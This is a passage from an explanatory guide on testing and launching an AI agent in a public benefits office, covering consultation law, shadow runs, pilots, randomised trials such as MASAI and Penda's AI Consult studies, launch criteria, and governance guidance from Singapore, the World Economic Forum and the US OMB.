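The law sometimes requires employers to consult workers. The United States has no general federal duty to consult employees about new technology, so a city's obligations depend mainly on state law and its union agreements. In the European Union, Directive 2002/14/EC requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially. The directive covers bodies that carry on an economic activity. This may exclude a benefits office, in which case national rules for public employees apply. In German federal agencies, for example, staff councils have a say over technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. That rule could cover an agent whose log records how quickly each officer reviews its proposals.

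The EU's AI Act adds a narrower duty. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide on eligibility for benefits. However, the duty concerns workers "subject to" the system, and it is debatable whether that describes officers who work alongside it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so employers need to check which date now applies.

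The EU's data protection law provides a separate basis for consulting claimants. An organisation that assesses a high-risk use of personal data must, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives.

None of these laws gives workers or claimants a right to help write the test. Schmitz and colleagues found that German agencies generally had well-established oversight only where a law required it, so an office that wants its officers' help with the test will probably have to arrange it itself.

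## Shadow runs, pilots and the decision to launch

After the agent passes the test that the officers helped to write, the benefits office knows only how it handles copies of old cases. The office can then run the agent on live cases without letting it affect the outcomes, and later let it affect the outcomes for a few claimants. If the stakes are high enough, the office can also run a randomised trial.

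### Live cases without effect

In a shadow run, the agent works on this month's messages under this month's rules, and nobody has chosen the cases. The office has to copy each message and record before an officer opens the case, so that the officer's decision can't leak to the agent.

The office receives 80 changes a working day, so in four weeks it gets 1,600, slightly more than the 1,550 pairs needed for its two-point margin. Reviewers need to check only the cases where the agent and the officer disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Suppose, with invented figures as before, that the two agree in 1,400 cases and disagree in 200. Reviewers settle all 200 disagreements and find the agent right in 90, the officer right in 80 and both wrong in 30. They also check a random 200 of the agreed cases and find six wrong, which suggests about 42 shared errors among the 1,400.

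agent: (1,358 + 90) / 1,600 = 90.5%

officers: (1,358 + 80) / 1,600 = 89.9%

The agent's 0.6-point lead depends only on the disagreements, so the rough estimate of shared errors doesn't affect it. The lower limit of the one-sided 95% interval is about −0.7 points, which is within the margin.

A shadow run can't show everything that would happen after launch. If the right step is to ask a claimant when her child will return, the question never reaches her, so the rest of the case goes untested. The agent's mistakes never enter the database, so the run can't show whether they would spoil the same household's next case. Most importantly, no officer reviews the agent's proposals and no claimant reads its letters.

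### What a pilot adds

In a pilot, the agent's work takes effect, but only for some cases or some staff. This can show whether people use that work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible errors. Penda's quality team reviewed the first version's advice in 100 random cases, rated it four or five out of five in 85 of them, and found no harmful advice. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct advice.

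The second version ran automatically and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Penda discovered several faults only by watching clinicians use it. An early design checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to change the advice. Another design had no green signal, so clinicians waited in case a warning appeared. After the rollout, observers in the clinics noticed that responses had slowed because many requests arrived at once. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. A shadow run at full volume might have revealed the delay, but not the clinicians' difficulty in changing advice they had already given.

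Penda also used a shadow mode to measure how staff responded to the tool's warnings. For clinicians without access, the tool ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have seen. At first, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so the clinicians who could see the warnings were hardly acting on them. After technical fixes and coaching, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with access and stayed at 40% among those without it.

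A pilot alone can't show what caused an improvement. If the average wait falls from ten days to six, the agent may be the cause, but the pilot may also have started in a quiet month, or the quickest officers may have volunteered for it.

### Randomising by case or by team

A randomised trial deals with this problem because people are chosen at random to get the agent, and a quiet month affects both groups alike. The office still has to decide what to randomise.

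If the agent decides cases by itself, the office can randomly assign each household to the agent or to officers. Assigning households is better than assigning messages, because a claimant's second case may depend on how the first one ended. This design fails when the agent proposes decisions to officers, because an officer may remember a rule from a proposal and apply it later to a case she decides without the agent. It also fails when both groups share a queue. If the agent saves time on its own cases and officers use that time for the others, both groups wait less and the trial shows no difference in waiting time. In these situations, the office should randomise officers, or whole teams with separate queues.

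Randomising officers costs statistical precision because one officer's decisions resemble each other. The sample has to be larger by this factor, which statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases per officer, and ρ measures how much more alike one officer's results are than those of different officers. A ρ of 0.02 roughly fits the ten officers in the example, whose accuracy ranges from 82% to 97%. If each decides 200 cases, the design effect is about 5, so the 2,000 cases carry as much information as 400 independent ones. Raising the total to 10,000 cases with the same officers would be equivalent to only about 480 independent cases. An office with ten officers would need other cities to join its trial before it could measure a small effect this way.

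### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared two ways of organising breast screening in Sweden. Under the usual method, two radiologists read every mammogram. Under the other, a commercial AI product first scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022.

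The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The researchers had fixed a margin of 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

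The AI method passed narrowly, because the interval's upper limit of 1.18 is below the margin of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance. The margin allowed about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women. The benefits office's margin is the same in relative terms, since a rise in errors from 10% to 12% is also a 20% increase.

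Other results also support adopting the AI method. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear under both methods. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

An interim safety analysis let the researchers check for harm without waiting years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which was evidence that detection had not declined. A benefits office could also combine fast and slow measures, with a weekly audit during the trial and a count of successful appeals a year later.

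MASAI tested one product in one country's screening programme. It tested the new reading rule and the detection support together, so its results can't separate their effects. The main result appeared more than three years after the last woman joined, by which time a supplier may have replaced its software.

A test on archived mammograms is faster but provides less information. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist, and would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests instead of 5.5%. Those figures are for the AI alone, so they can't show how radiologists would read a mammogram after seeing its score.

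### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda tested its tool in two studies, with rather different results. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult, which then used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The study compared 57 clinicians who had access with 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

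In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, which could have been chance, so a pilot that ended after that month would have missed most of the effect. The later gain followed repairs to the slow software and a coaching campaign that showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. An organisation that installs the tool without such a campaign may see a smaller benefit.

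The physicians judged written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves the care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

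*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured patient outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, the practitioners who provide most of this care, because an officer could hardly switch between working with and without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing the officer's group.

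Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The mix of clinics differed between the groups, with one clinic supplying 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool's effect could range from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one.

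The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Reliable evidence on hospital admissions and deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues found no harm that they attributed to the tool. However, they had not set a safety margin in advance, and they warn that finding no difference does not prove equal safety.

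As in the first study, the notes improved, with experts more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan recorded in the AI group. Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers ignored the advice in 23% of these cases and followed it only partly in another 57%. A benefits office that measured the quality of its case notes could likewise see the notes improve while claimants received the right amount no more often.

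At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, and clinicians made every decision in the Penda studies, so neither tested an autonomous agent. Agweyu and colleagues cite two randomised trials of medical chatbots, both published in 2026, that come somewhat closer because a chatbot holds a conversation itself. A benefits agent that changes a payment and sends the letter is more autonomous still. The MASAI and Penda results therefore don't show how often such an agent would fail, but the office can use their trial designs.

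### From results to a decision

Before the shadow run starts, the office should write down which results would permit a launch. The table shows an invented list, with results from the shadow run and a small pilot.

| Condition | Limit fixed in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with officers | Lower limit above −2 points | −0.7 points |
| Payments wrongly stopped | None | None in 1,600 cases |
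| Cuts without the legal notice | None | 3 in 1,600 cases |
| Extra errors for second-language claimants | At most 3 points | 2 points |
| Staff time, including phone calls | At most 8 minutes a case | 6.5 minutes |
| Return to the old process | Within one working day | Two hours in a rehearsal |

The agent passes on accuracy, as in READY's qualification step, because the lower limit of the estimate is above the threshold. The three missing notices still block the launch. At 20,000 changes a year, a rate of three in 1,600 would leave about 38 households without warning of a cut. The office can repair the fault and test again, or begin with a narrower job in which the agent handles only increases. It shouldn't now decide that three missing notices are acceptable.

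Even with no wrongly stopped payments in 1,600 cases, the true rate of wrongful stops could be almost 0.2%. The office might therefore require an officer to approve every stop, and pause the agent after a single wrongful one.

Someone has to be responsible for the decision to launch. The World Economic Forum's 2026 playbook recommends a written authorisation for each use of an agent, called an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. The profile records what the agent may do, which actions need approval, and what evidence the organisation requires before release. A deployment owner and a risk owner both sign it. A third person, the operations owner, supervises the live agent and can intervene. In the benefits office, the risk owner shouldn't be the manager who bought the agent.

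The playbook also requires the organisation to show before launch that it can pause the agent, withdraw its access and return the work to the previous process. Returning the work is harder than switching off the software. Officers now need 1,040 minutes a day for the 80 cases. After launch, the office might move staff elsewhere and keep only 500 minutes a day for this work. If the agent then failed, officers could decide only about 38 cases a day, and the backlog would grow by more than 400 in two weeks. They may also be out of practice. A realistic plan for returning the work therefore includes staff the office can recall, regular cases for officers to decide, and a log for restoring every record the agent changed, although the office can't take back letters that claimants have already read.

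### Guidance from Singapore, Davos and Washington

Singapore's IMDA recommends a gradual release that limits who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Its example is GovTech, which builds the government's digital services. In October 2025, GovTech gave its developers two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. The developers could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and couldn't connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections.

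During this first phase, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved connections, and had testers attack its safeguards. It also found that the agents asked for permission too often, so it let developers run some commands in a closed environment without approval. The second phase extends access to developers in other agencies and then to contractors, and adds approved tools one by one.

GovTech's case shows how an organisation can use one stage to prepare for the next. But IMDA's account gives no error rates and names no result that would have stopped GovTech from moving on. Programmers can also inspect an agent's code before they use it, whereas a claimant may have no way to tell that her payment is wrong. The benefits office could copy the sequence, starting with two experienced officers and only rent increases, but it should set a limit that the agent must meet at each stage.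 It should also not add new users and new tools in the same week, so that it can trace any new fault.

The World Economic Forum's profile has three phases, each ending with a gate that the agent passes only if the required evidence and signatures are in place. Later, the organisation deploying the agent widens its authority only after new evidence and a new approval. Riskier uses require stronger evidence.

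Both documents are voluntary, but Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, binds federal agencies. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies' duties include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency has to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that agencies had 365 days to document compliance and must publish any waivers.

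The high-impact category was still in use in late August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports the federal personnel agency's advice that AI tools for evaluating job applicants probably fall outside it. That advice shows a weakness in the category, since an agency can avoid the strictest duties by classifying a system as lower-impact. A federal AI agent that decided benefit changes would be hard to classify as lower-impact. The memorandum doesn't bind a city office, but the office could adopt the same duties.

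None of the three documents sets a number for acceptable accuracy, and only the US memorandum requires an agency to stop. Singapore's guidance is the most useful on the order of release, and the World Economic Forum's is the most useful on who approves a release.

### Which changes require a new test

An approval applies to the system that the office tested. IMDA suggests that organisations decide in advance which events will trigger a review, including a new model, a changed tool, a shift in the work, falling performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a lighter review for small changes, such as prompt refinements, and a full review for changes to the model or the level of autonomy.

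The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, though. One new sentence in the instructions could lead the agent to treat every absent child as having moved out. The office should repeat every test whose result the change could affect.

| Change | What the office repeats |
|---|---|
| New layout for the letter | Letter checks and a few complete cases |
| New wording in the instructions | Component tests and the whole-task test |
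| New model | Whole-task test, comparison with officers, shadow run and test of reviewers |
| New tool, such as access to bank details | Access tests, whole-task test and a limited pilot |
| New benefit rule | Whole-task test with new reference answers |
| Fewer cases sent to officers | Test of officers and agent together |

The row for a new model includes reviewers because their accuracy depends on the agent they check. The table also includes the new benefit rule, although nobody has changed the software.

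A supplier may update a model under the same name without telling the office, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of any replacement. The office can also run the same 200 cases every week and investigate when the results change.

Repeating a randomised trial for every new model is impractical. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published their results in June 2026. They describe the results as a benchmark for their time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. Penda designed AI Consult to make swapping models easy, but the trial's evidence doesn't necessarily apply to a new model. An office that wants to change models can keep the trial as evidence of how staff use the tool, and compare the old and new models on the same cases before switching.
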